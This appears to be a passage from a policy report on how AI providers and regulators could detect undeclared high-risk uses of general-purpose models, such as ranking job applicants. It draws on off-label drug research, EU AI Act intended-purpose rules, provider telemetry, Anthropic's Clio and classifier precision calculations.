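The off-label share in Quebec was about half the American share. Eguale attributes this mainly to the samples: the Quebec study covered every drug prescribed to adults, while the American study covered 160 drugs and included children. The share also depends on how off-label use is defined. Eguale considered only the reason for treatment, so an unapproved dose for an approved condition didn't count. Anyone measuring undeclared use of AI would have to make a similar choice, such as whether a customer support bot that starts answering in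 an untested language has changed its use.

### What a general-purpose model has and lacks

Medicine's methods for finding off-label use depend on a prescription record, a diagnosis code, a narrow label, a licensed prescriber and adverse-event reports. A general-purpose model that customers use through an API has a reasonable equivalent of the prescription record and, at best, partial equivalents of the others.

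API logs are in some ways better than prescription records, because software can automatically record the account, time and volume of requests. But a prescription also leaves traces with other organisations. The Quebec system combined doctors' entries with pharmacy claims and medical billing data, so a researcher could compare them. An AI company may hold the only log of a customer's requests, and under some contracts it doesn't keep the contents. If a customer downloads an open-weight model, the provider has no log of its use.

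The most important thing API logs lack is an equivalent of the diagnosis code, because they don't normally record the customer's purpose. Medical records often didn't link drugs to the reasons for prescribing them either, which Eguale names as a main obstacle to earlier research. The Quebec system recorded those reasons only because its designers made the field compulsory.

A provider could also ask for a purpose with every API key or every new system prompt. Keeping the answers accurate would be harder than adding the field. In Quebec, the doctor's entry also went into the patient's list of medical problems, so the doctor had her own reason to get it right. But the developer at the parcel company gains nothing by changing "customer support" to "ranking applicants". A provider could ask again whenever a system prompt changes substantially, and check a sample of the answers against what the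 customer's staff actually do, much as Eguale checked the electronic entries against charts.

Having to give a reason may also change what people do. For drugs on Quebec's restricted list, doctors had to justify the particular use or try other drugs first. Of those prescriptions, 2.9% were off-label, compared with 11% overall. Eguale thinks the restrictions probably explain the lower rate, although the drugs also differed. An employer that has to type "rejecting job applicants" into a form might ask its lawyers first, or it might type something vaguer.

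Researchers could copy the American logbook without help from AI companies. They could recruit several hundred employers and clinics and ask staff to note each use of a model, and the reason for it, on two working days every quarter. This would give a first estimate of the base rate, the share of all uses that are of the kind an investigator is looking for. It wouldn't identify particular companies that broke the rules, and an office that secretly tracks union organisers would be very unlikely to volunteer.

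Providers can't easily write a narrow label for the model itself. A drug label lists what the product is for, while a usage policy mostly lists restrictions. But a software firm could write a narrow label for a product built on the model, such as a tool for triaging adult emergency patients whose notes are in English.

Even in medicine, the amount of off-label use depends partly on how the label is written. At the time of Eguale's study, gabapentin had a second approved use in the United States but not in Canada, so the same prescription could be off-label in Montreal and on-label in the United States. Similarly, if a provider declared its model suitable for "business tasks", almost no business use would be undeclared, but customers still wouldn't know what the provider had tested.

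The qualified reviewer that Anthropic requires for high-risk uses is partly comparable to the licensed prescriber. But the reviewer only checks the model's recommendations, while a doctor decides whether to use the drug at all. Team-NB notes that doctors are accountable for using a device off-label and could put their professional registration at risk. A provider could come closer to this arrangement by requiring a named person at the customer's organization to approve each high-risk use before it starts.

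A difference of scale would still remain. The FDA defers to doctors' judgment about individual patients, but the parcel company's developer changed the treatment of 1,400 applicants with one paragraph of instructions. The case for trusting the user is much weaker when that user has no relevant training and never considers the people affected one by one. A hospital that uses a model for triage has many licensed staff, but someone in the IT department may write the system prompt.

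Adverse-event reports would be the hardest to reproduce for AI, and they don't work especially well in medicine. Eguale cites estimates that only 2% to 10% of adverse drug events lead to a spontaneous report. More than 9 million people took the weight-loss combination fen-phen before anyone discovered that it could damage heart valves. Such damage also has other causes, so it is difficult to trace to a drug.

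Job rejections are even harder to trace. With 1,400 applicants for 30 jobs, at least 1,370 people will be turned down however the company ranks them, and none of them can tell from the rejection letter whether a better system would have chosen them. Proposed AI incident reporting would help mainly where somebody has already noticed a problem. A hospital investigating delayed treatment could also ask whether a model had set the patient's priority. But an employer would have to compare hundreds of decisions to see a pattern, and people under secret surveillance can't report it until they discover it.

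## When does the law count an undeclared use as intended?

The EU's AI Act puts much heavier duties on a company that supplies software for ranking job applicants than on one that supplies a general writing assistant. If an employer uses the writing assistant to rank applicants, whether its provider has the heavier duties depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's current draft interpretation, a use can be intended even if neither the provider nor the customer mentioned it.

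### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The evidence for it is what the provider supplies in instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. An investigator can therefore rely on a slide shown to a personnel manager, without having to work out what the provider's staff privately hoped for. The definition is narrower than the FDA's, which also covers the circumstances of a sale.

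Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Ranking job applicants with a customer support account could fit this definition, since any provider could have foreseen that some customer would do it. The legal provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when managing risks, but foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

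("Legal provider" means a provider in the Act's sense, which can be a company that has never developed a model.)

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers systems that are products regulated by certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Those laws include the Medical Device Regulation, so some hospital software is high-risk by this route. For the second route, Annex III lists the relevant uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example, along with exam scoring and credit scoring.

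Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that don't materially influence a decision. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Commission's examples include classifying documents and reorganising information, without assessing the individual case. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which in EU data protection law includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. A tool that sorts applications into folders by vacancy might be exempt, but one that scores each applicant from 1 to 10 almost certainly isn't. A summary that ends with a sentence on how well the applicant fits the job would also be hard to defend as mere reorganisation. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

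Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the high-risk label either. Article 26 requires anyone who deploys a high-risk system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it, so a recruiter who checks the scores is doing what the Act already requires.

The provider's stated purpose matters less for practices that Article 5 bans, because the ban also covers the customer's use. Employers may not infer workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to infer who belongs to a trade union, but this ban might not apply if the parcel company's security office looks for union organisers through drivers' messages and phone locations, which mostly aren't biometric data. The tool could still be high-risk as a means of managing workers, and data protection law would also apply.

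### When the customer becomes the legal provider

If a distributor, deployer or other third party modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, Article 25(1)(c) makes that party its legal provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems and applies even if the party doesn't change the software. The new provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment, register it, and monitor it in use.

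The wording is awkward because the intended purpose is defined as what the provider states, and the parcel company can't change those statements. Presumably a deployer "modifies" the purpose by regularly using the system for something new. Team-NB's test of whether an off-label use is systematic would sensibly distinguish this from occasional misuse, though a manager who ranks applicants for every third vacancy would be a borderline case.

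### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, 2026. Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes, including general-purpose ones. An authority would start with everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, terms of service, the usage policy and marketing. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

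A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. The provider's limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all its materials.

Paragraphs 10 and 12 of the draft seem to conflict on foreseeable uses. Under paragraph 10, foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose, but under paragraph 12, foreseeability is a reason to count a use as intended. The two are compatible if a foreseeable use counts as misuse when the provider has clearly excluded it and as intended when the provider has left it open.

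Under the draft, companies whose usage policies permit high-risk uses under conditions could be treated as intending those uses. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both attach conditions to recruitment but don't exclude it. They could argue that their conditions "consistently limit" the system's application, which the draft mentions as an alternative to exclusion. But a policy that explains how to rank candidates responsibly looks more like evidence that the provider intends the use than that it doesn't.

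Customers can't avoid the classification by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to start from them, and reports that the Commission promised the final version by the end of 2026. The consultation closed on July 23, and Mayer Brown (2026) still described the text as a draft a week later. In the draft, the Commission also promises separate guidelines on Article 25, which its AI Office was still developing in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Neither the final version nor the Article 25 guidelines seem to have appeared by autumn.

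### The parcel company under three sets of facts

Suppose the parcel company is in the EU, the high-risk rules already apply, and authorities follow paragraph 12. The company has bought a finished general-purpose assistant and uses it to rank its 1,400 applicants. Who has which duties depends on what the assistant's developer has written and shown to customers.

| The developer's materials | Is ranking an intended use? | Legal provider | The parcel company's position |
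|---|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for every team", with no exclusions | Yes | The developer | Deployer |
| Recruitment clearly excluded in all materials | No | The parcel company | Legal provider and deployer |
| Recruitment excluded in the terms, but a sales demonstration shows CVs being ranked | Yes | The developer | Deployer |

If the developer markets its assistant for general use without an exclusion, it has to show that the assistant meets the high-risk requirements. As a deployer, the parcel company still has to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It also has to keep any logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

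The developer could argue in its defence that the parcel company became the legal provider by ranking people with the assistant. Article 25(1)(c) covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the developer could say it never classified its assistant that way. A court would probably reject this argument because it would reward the developer for misclassifying its own system. But the wording doesn't clearly rule the argument out, and the developer makes the initial assessment.

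If the exclusion is consistent, the parcel company replaces the developer as the legal provider of that system. The developer would ordinarily still have to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. It also adds fines for developers that don't comply. But the duty to help does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

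The same exclusion can give the parcel company the duties and free the developer from helping with them. The company would have to document a system whose training data it has never seen. It might still get some documentation from the developer, since the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to supply it to businesses that build on them. Article 25(4) also requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, and it has no matching exemption. Even so, the company would do better to stop ranking people or buy a tool made for recruitment, and the exclusion is presumably meant to encourage this.

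If the exclusion contradicts the sales material, the case is much like the one with no exclusion, but an investigator needs different evidence. The terms are on the website, but the demonstration may have taken place on a video call, so the investigator would have to get the slides from the customer or the sales team and show that they came from the developer.

The last point matters because the parcel company bought access through a reseller. The definition of intended purpose covers information that the provider supplies. If the reseller invented the CV demonstration, the developer could say that its own materials were consistent, and the reseller, as a distributor or other third party, might have become the legal provider by changing the purpose. If the developer gave its resellers the demonstration slides, it loses that defence.

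All three outcomes also assume that the AI company supplied a system. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and only a system can be high-risk. A chat assistant with its own interface is plainly a system, but in the original example the parcel company called a model through an API, and the parcel company's developer wrote the software around it. The AI company could argue that it supplied only a model and that the parcel company developed the ranking system. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use, under its own name. The parcel company could then have the provider's legal duties, regardless of what was in the brochures.

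### Dates and older systems

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. For Annex III uses such as recruitment, the Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For the product route, which includes some medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* page places that article in the third section, so a company that repurposes a system doesn't yet become its legal provider.

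The delay came partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the rules apply, until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A parcel company that starts ranking applicants in 2026 might therefore argue that it can continue after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

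It is unclear how long that protection would last. AI companies regularly withdraw old models, so the parcel company would eventually have to move its ranking to a new one, and an authority could well call that a significant change. It is harder to say whether rewriting the system prompt would count as one. In either case, the authority would need to know when the ranking started and what had changed since, and the company may not have recorded either.

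### Does a general-purpose system have an intended purpose?

The legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick object that the doctrine doesn't fit systems that have no particular purpose. The AI Act follows the pattern of product safety law, which works well for products like lifts. The manufacturer knows what the lift is for, tests whether it does that safely, and writes the instructions accordingly. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use on which to base the tests and instructions.

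The Act's definitions support this objection. Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A company can test a tool that screens warehouse applicants by choosing test applications, comparing the tool's scores with the judgments of experienced recruiters, and looking for differences between groups. If the purpose is "business tasks", it's hard to say what the company should measure. Deployers have a similar difficulty because they must ensure that their input data is representative "in view of the intended purpose".

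Paragraph 12 settles who is responsible for a system without limits, but doesn't remove this problem. The developer of an unrestricted assistant might have to show that it is fit for ranking applicants, scoring exams and assessing loan applications, with separate evidence for each. Most developers would probably find it cheaper to write exclusions. Customers could then keep using general assistants for the excluded purposes and become legal providers without realising it.

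The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier instead propose purpose limitation for models, which would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose and would restrict its use to that purpose. The idea comes from data protection law, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Under the proposal, a clinic that trained a model on patients' records to predict relapses couldn't later sell it to an insurer for setting premiums.

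This would be an improvement for a model built for a narrow purpose, like the clinic's, but it is less promising for a general-purpose model. The developer could state a purpose as vague as "processing text". If it listed 40 approved uses instead, customers would lose much of what they pay for. A possible compromise is a list that grows as the developer tests new uses. Investigators could check a use against it without interpreting brochures. But the list would not make it easier to find someone who ranked applicants with a model approved only for customer support.

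Defenders of the existing test can reply that general-purpose products do have purposes, and that marketing is evidence of them because sellers tell buyers what a product will do for them. A company with a web page for recruiters, a hospital case study and a sales team for police forces can hardly claim not to know what its model is for. Paragraph 12 covers this evidence well because it counts examples and product positioning as well as formal instructions.

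The reply is convincing for finished products and for developers that sell to particular industries. It is less convincing when a company sells plain access to a model and leaves customers to find their own uses. The parcel company's developer could tell without a brochure that a model which answers emails could also read CVs. Paragraph 12 would still treat that use as intended if the materials left it open, but this is a decision about who should bear the risk, and the marketing wouldn't be evidence of what the developer planned.

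For one type of harm, the EU already looks beyond a system's intended purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not supply a system for that purpose. Whatever purpose it declares, it also may not supply a system whose design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's recitals mention abuse detection as a possible safeguard, and suggest that companies that keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse.

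Hiring would be difficult to regulate the same way, because ranking applicants is lawful if the company meets the conditions. A developer required to prevent every foreseeable unlawful ranking would have to block lawful ones too, or find out what its customers do with the scores.

### What these rules reveal about actual use

The doctrine determines who has which duties once somebody knows how a customer uses a system, but it does little to help anyone find out. Under the draft, the developer classifies the system based on its own description of the system's purpose. Paragraph 12 doesn't require the developer to check that description against its traffic or to ask customers what they are doing.

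The EU's public database of high-risk systems would only partly help. Legal providers have to register their systems, and so do public authorities that deploy them, but Article 26, which sets the rules for deployers, doesn't require private employers to register. A search might therefore show that a recruitment tool exists without showing which companies use it. If the parcel company became the legal provider of its own ranking system, it would have to register the system, but someone in the personnel department would first have to realise that a new system prompt had made the company responsible for a regulated product.

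The written agreement under Article 25(4) has the same weakness. A parcel company that asked the AI company for an agreement would have to explain why it needed one, and so would declare its use. A company won't ask if it doesn't know about the duty or would rather not draw attention to itself.

The duty to tell applicants could be more useful, because it gives information to people outside the company. An applicant who receives a notice could complain, and a journalist or a union could collect notices from many employers. But only employers that comply send notices. If an applicant hears nothing, the company may not have used AI, or it may have broken the rule.

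Supervision is divided as well. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities still supervise unrelated customers. One regulator could therefore have the AI company's documents while another is responsible for the parcel company. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

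An authority has stronger tools for investigating, but it would first need a reason to suspect that a parcel company was ranking applicants with its customer support account. National bodies that enforce equality law can then get documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the legal provider or the deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems have to cooperate with investigations. The six months of logs could show how many applicants the company scored, although an AI company or reseller may hold them if the model runs through an API.

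## What can a provider learn from its own traffic?

A provider that keeps its customers' requests can often discover that a customer is using its model to score job applications, and may suspect this without reading any of the applications. Engineers call the records a service keeps about its own use "telemetry". These records range from the name on the invoice to the full text of every request and answer. The most informative records about a use also tend to reveal the most about the people involved.

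### From the sign-up form to the application

Sign-up details are the least intrusive records. The parcel company's consist of a name, a payment method and the words "customer support". A recruitment agency's name would suggest that its requests might concern job applicants, but the parcel company's name gives no such hint. The provider also receives an internet address with each request. In a 2025 usage study, Anthropic used such addresses to estimate where people were using Claude.ai, and left out traffic from hosting services. Business software often runs on these services, so the address would probably show only where a server is.

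A provider can learn more from volume and timing. The parcel company normally sends short questions all day and gets short answers back. One afternoon, it sends 1,400 requests of several pages each, and each answer is a number and a sentence. The company could be scoring job applications, but it could just as easily be sorting invoices or insurance claims. Timing is most useful when the provider can match it to an outside event. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A burst of long requests the morning after a job vacancy closes would be a similar clue. But Anthropic had already sorted the tax conversations by content, and a provider that looked only at timing would have to know about the vacancy.

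Some customers also send a user identifier with each request. Microsoft combines these identifiers with the content of requests to produce a report that the customer's staff can consult, which lists users who show a pattern of abuse. At the parcel company, the identifiers could show that all the long requests come from the personnel department.

System prompts and tool definitions are probably the best place to look. They are more intrusive to inspect, since they may contain a customer's business secrets, but they usually contain nothing about particular applicants. The parcel company's paragraph about warehouse work explains all 1,400 requests. A tool definition describes a function in the customer's software that the model may call. A function named "reject_candidate" suggests that the model's answer has consequences, while one named "save_note" reveals little. However, a developer can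 easily make both the system prompt and the tool definitions uninformative by writing "rate this text against the criteria below" and putting the criteria in each request.

The requests and outputs contain the names, addresses and work histories of people who have no contract with the provider. By reading them, the provider could determine whether the texts are job applications and whether the model scores or only summarises them. It could also judge whether the scores make sense, which it could not do from the other records.

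### From a flag to a sanction

Microsoft describes how it monitors the models it sells through its cloud service, including OpenAI's. Software looks for recurring content or behaviour that may break the rules. If it finds any, the system may select a sample of the customer's requests and answers, which AI models review by default. Employees review the material where necessary, but can open it only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. They confirm or correct the software's classification. Once the abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action.

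OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models, user reports and human review. It also lists hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. This works for abusive images that people share repeatedly, but not for job applications, because each one is new.

Adapted to résumé ranking, the sequence would go roughly like this:

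1. A classifier marks each request that seems to evaluate a job applicant.
2. The provider groups the marked requests by account, which separates a manager who once pasted in a CV from a company that has scored 1,400 of them.
3. An employee reads the system prompt and a few requests to rule out innocent explanations, such as a service that helps people improve their own CVs.
4. The provider asks the customer who reviews the scores and what it tells applicants.
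5. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the provider warns the customer, limits its access or closes the account.

OpenAI's description goes from human review to warnings and restrictions, and mentions the customer's explanation only under appeals. This order makes sense for a network of spam accounts but less for hiring, where the customer has the missing evidence. A provider that penalises customers before asking for it would sometimes cut off an employer whose recruiters had read every application.

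A provider may also be unable to see requests that customers send through an intermediary. Microsoft does not make its customers' prompts available to OpenAI, so monitoring those customers is up to Microsoft. If a provider does not keep requests, as under a zero-data-retention agreement, nobody can read them later, although software may still check them as they arrive.

### How Clio works

A classifier finds only what somebody has trained or instructed it to find. Anthropic built Clio partly to discover uses that nobody had thought to look for. It turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people are doing (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

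A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and ordinary code computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces one of Clio's prompts, which limits the answer to two sentences, rules out names and other proper nouns, and includes the instruction to "assume neither good nor bad faith". The model might summarize one of the parcel company's requests as "The user asks for a score for a job application against the requirements of a warehouse role."

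Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings around a chosen number of centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. A model reads examples from each group and writes a description and a title, such as "Evaluate job applications for warehouse positions". Because there can be thousands of groups, Clio arranges them under broader headings, and Anthropic's staff can browse the result as a map or a tree.

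To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The test measured whether Clio could recover topics, which is easier than recognising that a use breaks a rule. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Four measures protect privacy when Anthropic uses Clio for research. The model leaves private details out of each conversation's summary and out of each group's description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. It describes the last check as a grade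 from 1 to 5, where 5 means the description contains only general details.

The minimum number of accounts would hide the parcel company because its 1,400 nearly identical requests, though numerous enough, all come from one account. They would stay on the map only if Clio grouped them with similar requests from other employers, and the map would then show a common use but not who was responsible.

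For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts, and includes some of the API traffic that customers send it directly. In one investigation, Clio revealed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but staff found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

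Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a résumé or job application. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the personal details in these documents resemble those in requests to track somebody. A classifier meant to find surveillance could therefore flag a jobseeker's CV, and an investigator looking for either use in 2024 would have had to tell the two apart.

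Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads and don't automatically penalise anyone based on them. They also warn that Clio can't prove a use is absent and isn't suited to finding rare uses.

### Newer systems

By August 2026, Anthropic was calling the system Anthropic Insights and had begun running it for outsiders. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic applied them to about 250,000 conversations and returned only descriptions and counts. The researchers received most of the groups of conversations that described misuse. But the pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it couldn't have revealed an employer that ranked applicants through the API.

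The pilot's privacy rules would have prevented that in any case. Anthropic counts linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm that the published data must not cause. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This will protect people better but also hide more of the unusual uses.

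Anthropic warned the researchers about leading questions. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate how often problems occur. The remedy is to let the model answer "nothing notable". A provider studying hiring could easily make the same mistake by asking a model which rule each recruitment request broke. The model would probably report violations by employers that had committed none.

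Other researchers have tried to strengthen the privacy protection. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to give Clio's written descriptions a formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) provides one through differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the published result. It produces about 4,000 summaries and arranges them under about 70 themes. *CALLIOPE* (October 2026) works without embeddings. It checks that its groups make sense by showing a model several summaries from one group and one from another, then asking which doesn't belong. Even a perfect score on a group of employers' ranking requests would not show whether the employers had followed the rules.

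### What the studies found about business customers

Anthropic's 2025 study was its first to cover companies that use Claude through its API. Most of the largest categories involved software, but 1.9% of the API traffic fell under "process business & recruitment data". So businesses were sending a noticeable amount of recruitment material to a general-purpose model.

The 1.9% is a share of transcripts, not customers, so it isn't an estimate of how many companies rank applicants. One large recruitment platform or thousands of small employers could have produced most of it. The category also mixes recruitment with other business data, and it would include companies that format CVs as well as those that reject applicants. Anthropic generally published such categories only if they included at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts, so a practice confined to 200 employers wouldn't have had its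 own category.

The study also classified 77% of API transcripts as automation, meaning that the customer mostly handed over a complete task. Only 12% showed people working with the model step by step. On Claude.ai, the two kinds of use were nearly even. Anthropic's explanation is that businesses using the API supply the material, and the model's output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems".

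The classification describes only what happens inside the transcript, so the three-quarters of business use classed as automation may include cases where a person checks the output. The label would apply to a recruiter who sends one application, gets a score and then spends 20 minutes reading the application herself, as well as to a program that rejects the applicant immediately.

In January, a later study in the series (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of business API traffic, up from 28% in the previous report. Data from February showed slightly more collaborative use, both in API traffic and on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026). The June report used continuous daily sampling, while earlier reports had sampled single weeks. This should make it easier to notice short bursts of use, such as a recruitment round. The report also introduced a classifier that sorts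 the model's output into more than 30 types, such as documents, explanations and emails, though Anthropic notes that you can't tell what an output is for from its type.

### How many of the flags would be right?

None of these studies shows how many accounts break the rules by ranking applicants, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has 200,000 business accounts and 1,000 of them break the rules this way, a base rate of 0.5%. The provider's classifier gives one verdict per account. It catches 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 199,000.

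- True flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 0.02 × 199,000 = 3,980
- Precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 3,980) ≈ 18%

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category. In this example, more than four out of five flagged customers are innocent, even though the classifier sounds accurate. There are so many innocent accounts that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Catching all 1,000 offenders would raise precision only to 20%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 31%.

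The provider could improve on this by gathering more evidence about each account. Suppose it runs a classifier on 50 random requests from every account and flags the account if at least five trigger it. Suppose also that in an account that breaks the rules by ranking applicants, only 30% of requests trigger the classifier, because the company also uses the model for other things. In other accounts, 2% do. The provider would then expect about 15 of the 50 requests to trigger the classifier in the first kind of account and one in the second.

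If the requests are independent of one another, the probability of at least five hits is

P = 1 − Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4,

where p is the share of requests that trigger the classifier and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 50. With p = 0.30, the result is 0.9998, so the provider flags practically all 1,000 offenders. With p = 0.02, it is about 0.0032, which gives about 640 false flags among 199,000 accounts. Precision is now about 61%.

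However, requests from the same business are usually not independent. The parcel company's developer wrote one template, a fixed text into which the software inserts each new application. If the template's wording triggers the classifier once, it will probably do so nearly every time. This can also happen to an innocent customer, such as a charity that helps unemployed people improve their CVs. If the charity's template mentions job requirements and asks for a rating out of ten, the classifier could wrongly flag all 50 of its sampled requests for the same reason.

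In the worst case, every account uses a single template and the classifier treats all requests from an account alike, so fifty requests from an account contain no more information than one. An average hit rate of 2% among innocent accounts then means that 2% of them trigger the classifier every time and the others never do. Likewise, 30% of the offending accounts always trigger it and the others never do.

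| Method | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per account | 900 | 3,980 | 18% |
| 50 independent requests, flag at five hits | about 1,000 | about 640 | 61% |
| 50 requests from one template, flag at five hits | 300 | 3,980 | 7% |

Real accounts would fall somewhere between the last two rows. Many companies use several templates, and the inserted text also affects the classifier.

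Random sampling also works poorly when ranking is a small part of an account's traffic. If the parcel company sends 140,000 requests in a month and 1,400 of them (1%) concern applicants, a sample of 50 would most likely contain none of those. Even a classifier that catches 90% of ranking requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would have less than a 2% chance of flagging at least five requests in the sample.

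The provider could reduce both problems by grouping requests by template before sampling. It would sample a few requests from each template and count them as one piece of evidence, however often the customer had used that template. The parcel company's ranking template would then get its own sample instead of being lost among questions about late deliveries. An employee could also review the charity's template once and clear all the requests based on it. If a software vendor supplied the same template to 300 employers, one review might cover them all, at least for the template itself.

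### What a better classifier cannot settle

The example assumes that employers who rank applicants within the rules trigger the classifier no more often than anyone else. This assumption favors the classifier, because requests from these employers may be identical to requests from employers who break the rules.

Suppose that, besides the 1,000 offenders, another 3,000 accounts rank applicants with proper human review and tell the applicants about it. A perfect classifier for applicant ranking would flag all 4,000 accounts and no others. Only 1,000 of them have broken the rules, so its precision for violations would be 25%. More training data wouldn't raise that figure, because the classifier already makes no mistakes about what is in the requests.

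These two groups of employers differ in whether they carry out a review and notify applicants, and the provider's records usually show neither. OpenAI advises developers to have a person review outputs wherever possible before anyone uses them in practice, but it could seldom tell from the traffic who follows that advice.

The provider also can't tell from a score whether it determined an applicant's outcome. The parcel company might be testing the model on last year's applicants, whose cases are already closed. Or a recruiter might sort this year's spreadsheet by score, interview the top 60 and never open the other 1,340 applications. She might sincerely describe the scores as advice, even though they alone would have ruled out most applicants.

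Even a company that keeps a model out of hiring decisions can generate a lot of traffic about candidates. Anthropic uses Claude in its own recruitment to write job descriptions, prepare interview questions, draft messages to candidates, analyse hiring metrics and identify people to approach, but says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. Identifying people to approach involves picking some people over others, so a classifier might well mislabel it as screening applicants.

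Anthropic acknowledges in its June report that "usage data only carries so much information", and it has started to supplement the data with surveys, linking about 9,700 responses to the respondents' use of Claude. If a business customer's traffic suggests that it ranks job applicants, a provider could similarly ask how often a recruiter overrules the model. An employer that never reviews the scores would have a reason to give a reassuring answer, so someone would still have to check the answer against the employer's records.

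## What have enforcement reports revealed about surveillance?

Anthropic and OpenAI employ investigators to find people misusing their models, and both publish reports on some of the cases. These reports cover surveillance far more than hiring or medicine. The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026), which describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the customers in its surveillance cases worked for governments or sold to them. Anthropic says all of them broke its ban on surveillance without consent and tried to get around its controls.

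### A company that sorted people by their posts

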